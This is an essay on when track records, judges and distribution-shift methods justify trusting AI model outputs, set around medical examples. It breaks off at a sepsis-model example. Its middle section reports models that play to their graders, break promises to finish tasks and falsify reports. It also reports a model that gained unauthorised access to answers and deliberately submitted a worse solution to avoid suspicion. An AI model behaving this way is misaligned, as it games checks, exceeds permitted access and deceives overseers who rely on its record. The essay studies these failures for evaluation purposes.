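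Researchers still cannot fully explain how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand their mechanisms fully. The team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and investigating why a model misbehaved. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors has become more urgent. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

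Lindsey also gives a reason not to rely on the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A user who asks such a model for its reasons may therefore get a sensible argument that omits much of what led to the answer.

Even a partial explanation can be a good reason for or against believing an output. Suppose a tool showed that the classifier detects effusions by the curved upper edge that fluid forms when a patient is upright. Many patients at hospital B lie down for their X-rays, and in that position the fluid spreads out behind the lung and the edge often disappears. The radiologists would then have a specific reason to doubt the classifier's negative reports on those patients, without labelling any images. But they would also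 need a reason to believe the tool, and the best one would be its past success on models whose workings people already knew.

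## Arguments from a model's track record

Most people who rely on a model do so because it has worked before. A track-record argument infers a model's reliability on a new case from its successes on earlier ones:

1. The model was right about *k* of the *n* cases that somebody checked.
2. The new case comes from the same population as the checked cases, by the same kind of random selection.
3. The model is therefore probably right about the new case, with a probability of roughly *k*/*n*.

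Under Goldman's theory, a doctor can have a justified belief without making this argument, as long as the classifier is reliable. But a doctor who does make it is drawing an inference, so both premises must be justified too. We can establish the first by counting and use statistics to work out how much we can conclude from the count, but the second is much harder to establish.

### How much a count supports

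The classifier at hospital A was right about 1,900 of 2,000 images. With *r* = *k*/*n* = 0.95, the usual 95% interval is

*r* ± 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*),

or about 94% to 96%. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 2,000 images came from only 200 patients, ten images each, and the classifier got each patient's images either all right or all wrong. The images would then provide no more information than 200 independent ones, and the interval would be 92% to 98%.

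The formula also fails for a model that has made no errors, since it gives an interval of zero width around 100%. For such a model it is better to ask how high the error rate could be without anyone having seen an error. If each output has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in *n* independent cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use this formula for software that must process many inputs without failing once. The chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting it to 5% gives

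*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If the true error rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run of *n* cases would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Checked cases, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that a model errs less than once in 10,000 cases therefore requires about 30,000 cases without an error. A single error raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases. The test is also hard to pass. A model that errs exactly once in 10,000 cases has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without an error. It would need an error rate of about 1 in 600,000 to have a 95% chance.

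Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, were concerned with much rarer failures. Designers of flight-control software may have to keep the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight below one in a billion. A system at that limit would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

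Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what a person should believe after a program has run without failing. They calculated that, for someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has an even chance of running for another *t* hours. Someone who needs a program to have an even chance of running for a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, must therefore be nearly convinced that it is that reliable before the test begins.

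That prior conviction might come from the developer's earlier products. But if all we know is that a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or 92%. Even this figure assumes the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure how similar two programs are.

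Fixing the errors that testing reveals is worthwhile, but it complicates the record because the repaired program is a new program, and a bad repair can make it worse by any amount. The returns also diminish, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. This less than fourfold improvement took nearly twelve times as much testing in total.

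Computers have since made tests much easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this and add that they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could establish. But they point out that once tests are easy to run, the main doubt may be whether the procedure for judging the answers can be trusted. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to make about 30 errors in 30,000 cases, while one that has learned the labellers' mistakes may appear to make none.

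None of this does much to weaken the argument as a justification for belief. Someone who knows nothing about a model's accuracy and then sees it get 500 out of 500 cases right should assign a probability of 501/502, or 99.8%, to its being right about the next one. That would meet any plausible standard for justified belief. The 0.6% bound on the error rate matters more to a company that plans to use the model on 100,000 patients, because the clean record is compatible with errors in 600 of them.

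### AI prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatment without an office visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently review every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

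If the physicians found no errors, the first stage would bound the error rate at about 3% and the second at about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only a share *d*, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). Suppose each physician misses half of the errors. In the first stage, two physicians whose misses are independent would together catch 75%, so the bound would be 4%. The second stage has only one reviewer, so its bound would be 1.2%.

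To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. If physicians agreed with exactly 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% interval for the true rate of agreement would run from about 89% to 98%. A system with a true rate of 90% would reach the target about one time in seventeen. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 60% chance of not occurring among 500 patients, so the condition on adverse events can't exclude rare ones.

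These guarantees are modest but probably reasonable for acne, where the first treatments are fairly safe and a patient can message a doctor. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla, the permission lasts twelve months and is not an endorsement, and the company can't disclaim liability for harm that its system's outputs cause.

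An earlier pilot in Utah shows how a record can change when a system goes into use. Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a similar review scheme, in which physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Before the launch, a state spokesperson told Axios that, by Doctronic's own data, the system's recommendations matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

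Someone who had inferred in January that the system's 99% record would continue would have expected about one disagreement in 100 renewals, but the reviewing physicians disagreed with nine. The system may not have become worse, since the two figures may measure different things, the second sample was small, and the physicians were Doctronic's own.

### When people check the easy cases

Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of the cases a program will meet in use. People seldom choose cases to check at random. They check the ones whose right answers are easy to get, and these are often the ones the model is more likely to get right.

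Suppose hospital B reads 5,000 images. The classifier correctly classifies 98% of the 4,000 easy ones and 60% of the 1,000 hard ones, or 90.4% overall. The radiologists can establish the right answer for 90% of the easy images but only 10% of the hard ones, because the rest would need further scans. They check the classifier on these 3,600 easy images and 100 hard ones, and find that it got 3,588 of the 3,700 right. Its record is 97%, with a 95% interval of about 96.4% to 97.5%. This interval excludes the true figure of 90.4%, and checking more images in the same way would narrow it without correcting the error.

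Whether an output gets checked can also depend on the output itself, as when patients appeal against a diagnosis. If doctors at hospital A had ordered CT scans only for the 84 patients whose portable images the classifier labelled positive, their records would contain 48 correct positives and 36 false alarms, but none of the 32 patients whose disease the classifier missed. They might conclude that the classifier finds every case of the disease, when it finds 60%.

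The remedy is to choose cases at random and establish the right answer for each, including the difficult ones. If Nolla draws its monthly 10% sample at random, that sample will be a better guide to the system's overall accuracy than the larger group of cases it reviews because something went wrong. The larger group is useful for finding faults, but it may never include patients who simply got a less effective cream. If the checked and unchecked cases differ in a known way, such as the proportion of portable images, there are also methods to correct for the difference.

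### Models that behave differently when tested

Even carefully chosen test cases can differ from real ones in unnoticed ways that affect the model's output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise the hospital where an X-ray was taken instead of features of the disease. Test cases for language models can also differ from real ones because they often contain signs that the task is a test.

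The worry comes from how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually an automatic program) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, instead of learning to do what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking.

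A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Their track records will be equally good, so to tell them apart, researchers have to find out what each model would do if the grader rewarded something different.

Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model had learned about its grader. They further trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, memos and training manuals. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded one style of programming and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers left out any description of models acting on these preferences, so that neither copy could simply imitate an example. They then gave both copies the same programming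 tasks.

The measure is easiest to see in the team's shorter account, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. If *f* is a style, the gap is

(share of outputs with *f* when the grader wants *f* and the other party doesn't) − (share with *f* when the other party wants *f* and the grader doesn't).

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. The test needs two parties because, when only one party's preference was changed in earlier work, models sometimes inferred that everybody else wanted the same thing. A model that was trying to please its users could then look as if it was trying to please the grader.

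The researchers tested the measure on models whose leanings they already knew. They had trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. Redwood Research supplied a version that had learned to cheat on programming tests by editing them. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

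The main experiment used four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts between other parties.

Programming style is harmless, so the researchers also tried honesty. In one task the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish the work without it. The figures are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

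| | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any of the documents, so most of the gap came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. Results were similar on a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

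This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it has learned about its grader, but weaker evidence about how common or serious the problem is. The increase comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from checkpoints that hadn't had the safety training a released model would get. The extra documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

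Other evidence suggests that o3 isn't the only model with this problem. Højmark and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic on its own models. In one, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In another, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the right answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

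If a model is more accurate when its input contains signs of a test, then whether someone is checking affects whether the output is right. Suppose a hospital's language model is right in 99% of cases where the input contains such signs and in 85% of the rest. If all the checked cases contain them, its recorded accuracy will stay near 99% however many cases the staff check.

Hospitals can reduce this risk by deciding at random which cases to check after the model has answered, so that nothing in the input can reveal which cases they will choose. A reward-seeking model that always expects a check might be very reliable, but only as long as it expects one. Random checks don't help if the reviewer is easy to fool. If a model has learned to win its grader's approval, its answers may look right to a busy doctor even when they are wrong, and the doctor's approvals would then be a poor record of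 how often the model is right.

The X-ray classifier is much less exposed to this problem because it takes an image, returns a score, and has presumably learned nothing about graders.

### Checking a source against itself

Track-record arguments also go wrong when someone uses a source to check itself. Jonathan Vogel gave the best-known example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a gas gauge that works well. She believes what it indicates, though she has never had any reason to think it works well. One day she sees that the gauge reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion. She does the same on many other days and infers that the gauge is reliable.

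Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge. She never looked in the tank. The trouble for reliabilism is that it seems to approve of every step:

1. Roxanne sees what the gauge reads, and her eyesight is reliable.
2. She believes that the tank is as the gauge indicates. The gauge works, so this way of forming beliefs is reliable too.
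3. She validly infers that the reading matches the tank.
4. She generalises from many such matches, and generalising from many varied cases is conditionally reliable.
5. By Goldman's clauses, her belief that the gauge is reliable is therefore justified.

Castro, the doctor who believes a program without knowing anything about it, could do the same. Castro's diagnoses all come from the program, so if Castro used them as the right answers after 200 patients, the program would score 200 out of 200, and Castro could calculate that its error rate was below 1.5%.

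In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that this difficulty, which he called the problem of easy knowledge, affects any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know that it is reliable. In his other main example, a father looks at a table and tells his son that it is red. The son worries that it may be a white table under red lights. The father replies that since the table is red, it can't be white under red lights. His inference is valid, but it doesn't answer the son's worry. A doctor would reason the same way by concluding from a classifier's report that the patient has an effusion, and from this that the report isn't a false positive caused by a chest drain.

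The obvious solution to Cohen's problem is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. People can meet this requirement for a classifier by checking its outputs against CT scans. But they can't meet it for the senses, because testing eyesight requires using eyesight or another sense, so the requirement leads to scepticism. Cohen's problem is therefore a dilemma between making knowledge too easy and making it impossible.

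William Alston had examined the second half of the dilemma in 1986. One can argue that perception is reliable because it has usually been right, but nobody could accept the premises of this argument without trusting perception. Alston called this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary circularity, in which the conclusion is among the premises, and he argued that it doesn't stop the argument from justifying its conclusion. If perception is reliable, and a person doesn't need to establish this first, the premises are justified and support the conclusion. Alston also saw that the argument is useless for deciding which sources to trust, because someone who consults a crystal ball could defend the crystal ball in the same way.

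Some externalists accept the consequences. James Van Cleve has argued that we should put up with easy knowledge if the only alternative is scepticism. Michael Bergmann holds that circular support is harmless for someone who has no doubts about a source, but worthless for someone who doubts it and wants to settle the question. Most people who ask whether a classifier works at hospital B are in the second position.

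Michael Titelbaum developed another reply in 2010, which is that Roxanne's procedure is at fault because it could never have produced evidence against the gauge. If the gauge had been stuck on "full", she would still have recorded a perfect match every time. The matches are certain whether or not the gauge is reliable, so they shouldn't change anyone's confidence in it.

A reliabilist can make this point by saying that Roxanne's method as a whole is unreliable. Suppose half of all gauges work and the other half are stuck. Drivers who use her method will conclude that every gauge is reliable, so the method will be right only half the time. This diagnosis seems correct, but it doesn't follow from Goldman's 1979 clauses. They assess inferences one at a time, and each of Roxanne's is conditionally reliable. His clause about other available processes doesn't obviously help either, because if she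 had looked in the tank, she would have found that the gauge was accurate. The reliabilist therefore has to assess whole procedures as well as single steps, and must again choose how broadly to describe them.

### Models judging models

Few people would accept Roxanne's argument about a single gauge, but a similar mistake is easy to make with two models. Human checking of a language model's answers is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second model grade them. How strongly the second model's approval supports an answer depends on how often it approves wrong ones.

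Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Two judges each approve 90% of the right answers, but one also approves 20% of the wrong answers and the other approves 90% of them.

| | Judge that passes 20% of wrong answers | Judge that passes 90% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 720 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Wrong answers approved | 40 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| All answers approved | 760 | 900 |
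| Share of approved answers that are right | 95% | 80% |

Approval from the first judge raises a user's confidence from 80% to about 95%. Approval from the second leaves it at 80%, because that judge is equally likely to approve right and wrong answers. In general, if a judge approves a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *a*/*b*. Here the odds start at 4 to 1. The first judge's approval multiplies them by 4.5, giving 18 to 1, and the second's multiplies them by 1.

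A judge that resembles the model it grades is likely to have a high *b*, since it will tend to accept the same wrong answers. The extreme case is a model that grades itself and always approves, which repeats the problem with Roxanne's gauge. A judge from another company can also share the model's errors, even if neither was copied from the other.

Long before language models existed, engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the output that most versions agreed on. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, and versions failed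 together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are simply harder than others. The second reason is enough on its own. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong about 1% of easy images and 41% of hard ones, and one image in ten is hard. Each is then wrong about 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5% of all images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 0.25% of images. But even if the errors are independent among the easy images and among the hard ones, both are wrong about

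0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.7%

of all images, nearly seven times as many. When the first classifier is wrong, the second is wrong about a third of the time, not 5% of the time. The excess over independence equals the variance of the error rate across images, so the more the images differ in difficulty, the less a second opinion is worth.

Language models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models with similar designs or from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and companies differed.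 In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The models in both studies are now old, but the finding about accuracy suggests that making models more accurate won't by itself remove the problem.

Models can usefully check each other. The first judge in the table is a model, and its approval is strong evidence. Some tasks, unlike reading X-rays, allow much stricter judges. A program that can check every step of a mathematical proof will pass almost no invalid proofs, even if the model that wrote them is usually wrong.

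To find out which kind of judge they have, people need a set of answers that they have checked by some other method. If the judge passes about 20% of wrong answers, a test on 200 wrong answers can estimate that rate to within about six percentage points. The estimate is itself a track-record argument, so it applies to new cases only if the judge meets similar mistakes there. Butler and Finelli show how badly an assumption of independence can mislead when nobody has tested it for long enough. If three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and failures coincide once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely reveal no coincidence. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate the rate of joint failure at about three in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

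A judge can also become less useful over time if developers train a model on its approval, because training then favours any answer the judge passes, including wrong ones. Suppose the model in the table starts with the first judge, which passes 20% of its wrong answers, and training continues until the judge passes 90% of them. The model still answers 80% of the questions correctly, but the judge's approval rate has risen from 76% to 90%. Anyone who treats those approvals as a track record will think the model has improved.

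## Estimating accuracy where the right answers are unknown

Hospital A has 2,000 X-rays with known diagnoses. Hospital B has thousands of X-rays but no diagnoses to score the classifier against. Four in five of B's images come from portable machines, so the classifier's overall score of 95% at A doesn't apply directly to B. Researchers have devised many ways to adjust such a score using unlabelled images. Each relies on an assumption about how the two hospitals' data are related, and the images alone can't show whether that assumption is true.

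### Reweighting hospital A's results

If the classifier is as accurate on each type of image at B as it was at A, its accuracy on B's mix of images is 86%. Weighting each of A's images by its type's share at B divided by that type's share at A gives the same figure. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for standard images and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for portable ones. The right answers then have a total weight of 1,568 × 0.25 + 332 × 4 = 1,720 out of 2,000, or 86%.

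Statisticians call this importance weighting. To state it generally, let *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) be the probabilities of image *x* at hospitals A and B, and let *c*(*x*) be the probability that the classifier's output for *x* is right. Then

accuracy at B = Σ *b*(*x*) *c*(*x*) = Σ *a*(*x*) *w*(*x*) *c*(*x*), where *w*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)/*a*(*x*).

The last sum is a weighted average over A's images, so A's labels are enough to estimate it. But the formula uses the same *c*(*x*) for both hospitals, which assumes that among patients with a given image, the same share have the disease at A and at B. Researchers call a change in the mix of inputs a covariate shift if the relation between image and diagnosis stays the same. The formula also fails if B has images of a kind that never occurs at A, because the weight would then involve dividing by zero.

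Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The 86% figure depends mostly on A's 400 portable images, and its 95% interval, about 83% to 89%, is three times as wide as the interval for A's own score.

Nobody can estimate how probable a whole X-ray is. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that people can instead weight a few "slices" of the data that matter to the model's errors. The two types of image are such slices. Weighting by slice assumes that the classifier is equally accurate within each slice at both hospitals, which can be false even if every image means the same thing everywhere. Suppose a fifth of B's portable images are of children, compared with 10 out of 400 at A. At A, the classifier's accuracy is 60% on portable images of children and 84% on other portable images, so weighting these two groups separately lowers the estimate for B from 86%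 to 83%.

The mix of images can also change because one hospital has more sick patients. In a label shift, the share of sick patients changes, but the images of both sick and healthy patients look the same as before. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same data can fit both a covariate shift and a label shift, with a different accuracy under each.

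For example, the classifier flagged 21% of A's portable images as showing disease, catching 60% of the sick patients and clearing 89% of the healthy ones. Suppose it flags 40% of B's portable images.

| What is the same at both hospitals | Share of B's patients who are sick | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| How often a positive or negative report is right | 29% | 77% |
| How often the classifier is right about sick patients and about healthy ones | 59% | 72% |

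In the top row, 57% of positive reports and 90% of negative ones are right, as at A, so accuracy is 0.4 × 57% + 0.6 × 90% = 77%. In the bottom row, 0.6*s* + 0.1125(1 − *s*) = 0.4, where *s* is the share of patients who are sick, so *s* is 59%. Most of B's patients are therefore sick in the bottom row but not in the top row, and B's unlabelled images are consistent with both.

Choosing between them requires knowing why B flags more images. If B admits more people with the same disease, label shift is the natural assumption, since disease causes the shadows on an X-ray. Some changes fit neither row. Hatherley gives the example of a hospital that replaces its record software, so that the same information reaches a model in a different format. The altered sharpening software at hospital C is similar.

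### Two worlds with the same data

A simple proof shows that no method can work without such assumptions. It compares two possible situations at hospital B, which we can call the stable world and the changed world.

| | Stable world | Changed world |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on B's standard images | 98% | 98% |
| Accuracy on B's portable images | 83% | 50% |
| Accuracy on all of B's images | 86% | 60% |

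1. In the stable world, the relation between image and diagnosis is the same at both hospitals, so reweighting gives the right answer.
2. To get the changed world, keep everything at A and every image at B, and change only which of B's patients have the disease. The classifier's output depends only on the image, so it stays the same too. For any group of similar portable images, we can suppose that half the patients have the diagnosis the classifier reports and half don't.
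3. A method that uses only A's labelled images and B's unlabelled ones has the same data in both worlds, so it gives the same estimate in both.
4. The true accuracies are 26 points apart. An estimate within 13 points of the truth in one world is therefore more than 13 points out in the other.

More images from B wouldn't help, because they would also be the same in both worlds. The classifier's weights would be the same too, so even a complete explanation of how it works wouldn't settle the matter without some knowledge of B's patients.

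Garg and colleagues prove a more general result. If the classifier could be any function, its accuracy in a new place can be worked out only if the data and the assumptions together determine the relation between input and label. Suppose two classifiers give different diagnoses for one small group of images and agree on everything else. If the accuracy of both could be worked out, the difference would show how often each diagnosis is right in that group. Repeating this for every group would reveal the whole relation. Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best possible one.

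The changed world is far-fetched for images that settle the diagnosis, since a picture of a large effusion shows an effusion wherever it was taken. But a hazy patch on the lung may look the same at two hospitals and usually mean pneumonia at one and heart failure at the other. The proof requires only that the changed world fits the data. How likely that world is depends on what people know about B from other sources.

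### Error bounds and confidence

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a well-known bound on how badly a classifier can do in a new place. For a given family of classifiers,

error at B ≤ error at A + *d*/2 + *λ*.

*d* measures how different the two hospitals' images are. It is twice the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees at A and how often it disagrees at B. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate it. *λ* is the lowest sum of errors at A and B that any single classifier in the family could achieve, and estimating it requires labels from B. The error at A and *d* are the same in the stable and changed worlds, so only *λ* can differ between them.

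People who use the bound usually assume that *λ* is small, meaning that some classifier in the family would do well at both hospitals. Even if *λ* is small, the bound may be useless for X-rays. When the family is flexible enough to tell the hospitals' images apart, *d* is close to its maximum of 2, and Rafferty and Rajan's network could almost always recognise which collection an X-ray came from. If the error at A is 5%, the bound then guarantees only that the error at B is at most about 105%.

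Other methods give an estimate instead of a bound, and many start from the classifier's confidence in each output. If that confidence were accurate at B, the average confidence would equal the classifier's accuracy there. However, networks whose confidence is accurate in one setting often become overconfident in another. Garg and colleagues therefore use confidence only to count doubtful cases. At hospital A the classifier was wrong about 5% of images, so they would choose the confidence level that 5% of A's images fall below, say 70%. If 14% of B's images have confidence below 70%, the method estimates an accuracy of 86%.

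Garg and colleagues tested this on collections of images and text whose correct labels they knew but withheld from the method. The estimates were mostly within about five points of the true accuracy. They were worse when the categories included kinds of things absent from the training data, as when a network trained on some breeds of dog has to recognise others. On four sets of such tests, the average error ranged from 7 to 18 points, compared with 22 to 30 points for simply averaging the confidence.

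They also studied a simple artificial case in which a classifier relies partly on a real sign of the label and partly on a feature that tends to accompany the label, as chest drains accompany disease. Their method estimates accuracy correctly if only the strength of that association changes, but it can overestimate accuracy if the real sign becomes fainter. Its estimate would be 26 points too high in the changed world at hospital B, because the images and the classifier's confidence in each of them are the same as in the stable world.

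Another method trains two networks on the same data from different random starting points and estimates the error rate as the share of new cases on which they disagree. When Garg and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of digits from other sources, this method's estimates were off by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for the confidence method. When there are only two possible diagnoses, disagreement does guarantee a minimum for the two networks' combined error rates, without further assumptions. Exactly one network is wrong each time they disagree, so if they disagree on 30% of B's images, their error rates add up to at least 30%. They may still be wrong when they agree, since both may be making the same mistake.

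Newer methods are more accurate, but the proof still applies to them. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls the problem "ill-posed" if the new population can differ from the old one in any way. Its method looks for the population closest to the original that matches selected statistics of the new data, and it estimates error 30% to 70% better than earlier methods on several kinds of shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* addresses a harder problem than most, in which the population changes and data quality deteriorates at the same time. It notes that methods of this kind commonly assume that the relation between input and label is unchanged.

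### Prediction sets

Doctors may care less about an overall figure than about which diagnoses they can rule out for the patient in front of them. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. At hospital A it would work as follows:

1. For each of the 2,000 labelled images, the staff calculate a score for how badly the true diagnosis fits the classifier's output.
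2. They sort the scores and take the 1,801st smallest as a cut-off.
3. For a new image, they keep every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the order. The set therefore contains the true diagnosis with a probability of at least 1,801/2,001, or 90%. This holds for any classifier, however opaque or inaccurate, but a poor one produces more sets that contain both "disease" and "no disease", which don't help the doctor.

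Step 3 works only if the old and new images are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. B's images aren't exchangeable with A's. Statisticians have extended the method to covariate shift, where it needs the importance weights, and to label shift. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how well the basic method performs when its assumption is false. They aimed for 90% in each case.

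| Source of the cut-off and new setting | True label in the set | Same, for the worst category |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human movements, then other people's movements | 88% | 70% |
| Recorded human movements, then another dataset with a different sensor | 50% | 0% |
| Clip art, then photographs | 98% | 19% |
| Sketches, then photographs | 97% | 46% |

The results for clip art are especially worrying because the overall figure was well above the target, yet the method succeeded only 19% of the time for one category. Calculating a separate cut-off for each category raised the worst clip art result to 86%. For sketches it raised the worst result to 62%, but the average set grew from about 5 labels to 14. It had almost no effect with the different sensor. Nothing in the original data indicated beforehand which of these would happen.

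Han and colleagues also prove a version of the two-worlds result. Two populations can both fit all the available data yet require different cut-offs. A rule that works for both must then produce needlessly large sets in one of them. The guarantee is easy to achieve, because a set that lists every possible diagnosis always includes the right one, but labels from the new setting are needed to make the sets small enough to be useful.

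### Equal test scores and unequal accuracy in use

The uncertainty that arises when we imagine using one classifier on different patients also arises when several classifiers could be used on the same patients. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that score equally well on the test set. Such models may behave differently outside the test set, and the developer can't use the test score to choose between them.

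Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects *β* others a day at first and remains infectious for *D* days. Early on, cases grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 5 just as well as *β* = 0.25 and *D* = 20. But if nobody is immune at the start, 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 48% in the second.

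D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real data. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a developer can use any one of them to stand for the group. The researchers built 1,000 models that predicted pressure inside the eye from different choices of variant, using data on mostly British people. All the models did about equally well on other British people, but their results on a non-British group varied far more. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two groups was only 0.135, so for the non-British group, choosing the model that did best on British people was hardly better than choosing at random.

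D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The classifiers' accuracy on the usual test was almost identical, at 75.9% with a spread of about 0.1 points. The researchers then gave models like these harder tests designed for particular uses, in areas that included medical imaging and language. In every area, they found differences between models that hadn't shown up in the ordinary scores.

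The models are now old, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their age, and it creates a difficulty for reweighting by type. Two classifiers could both classify 83% of A's portable images correctly, yet one might keep that rate at B while the other drops to 70%, because they rely on different features of the image. Even if B's patients were medically just like A's, small differences in the scanner could affect the two classifiers differently.

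### A sepsis model at hundreds of hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores patients' risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company had used data on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

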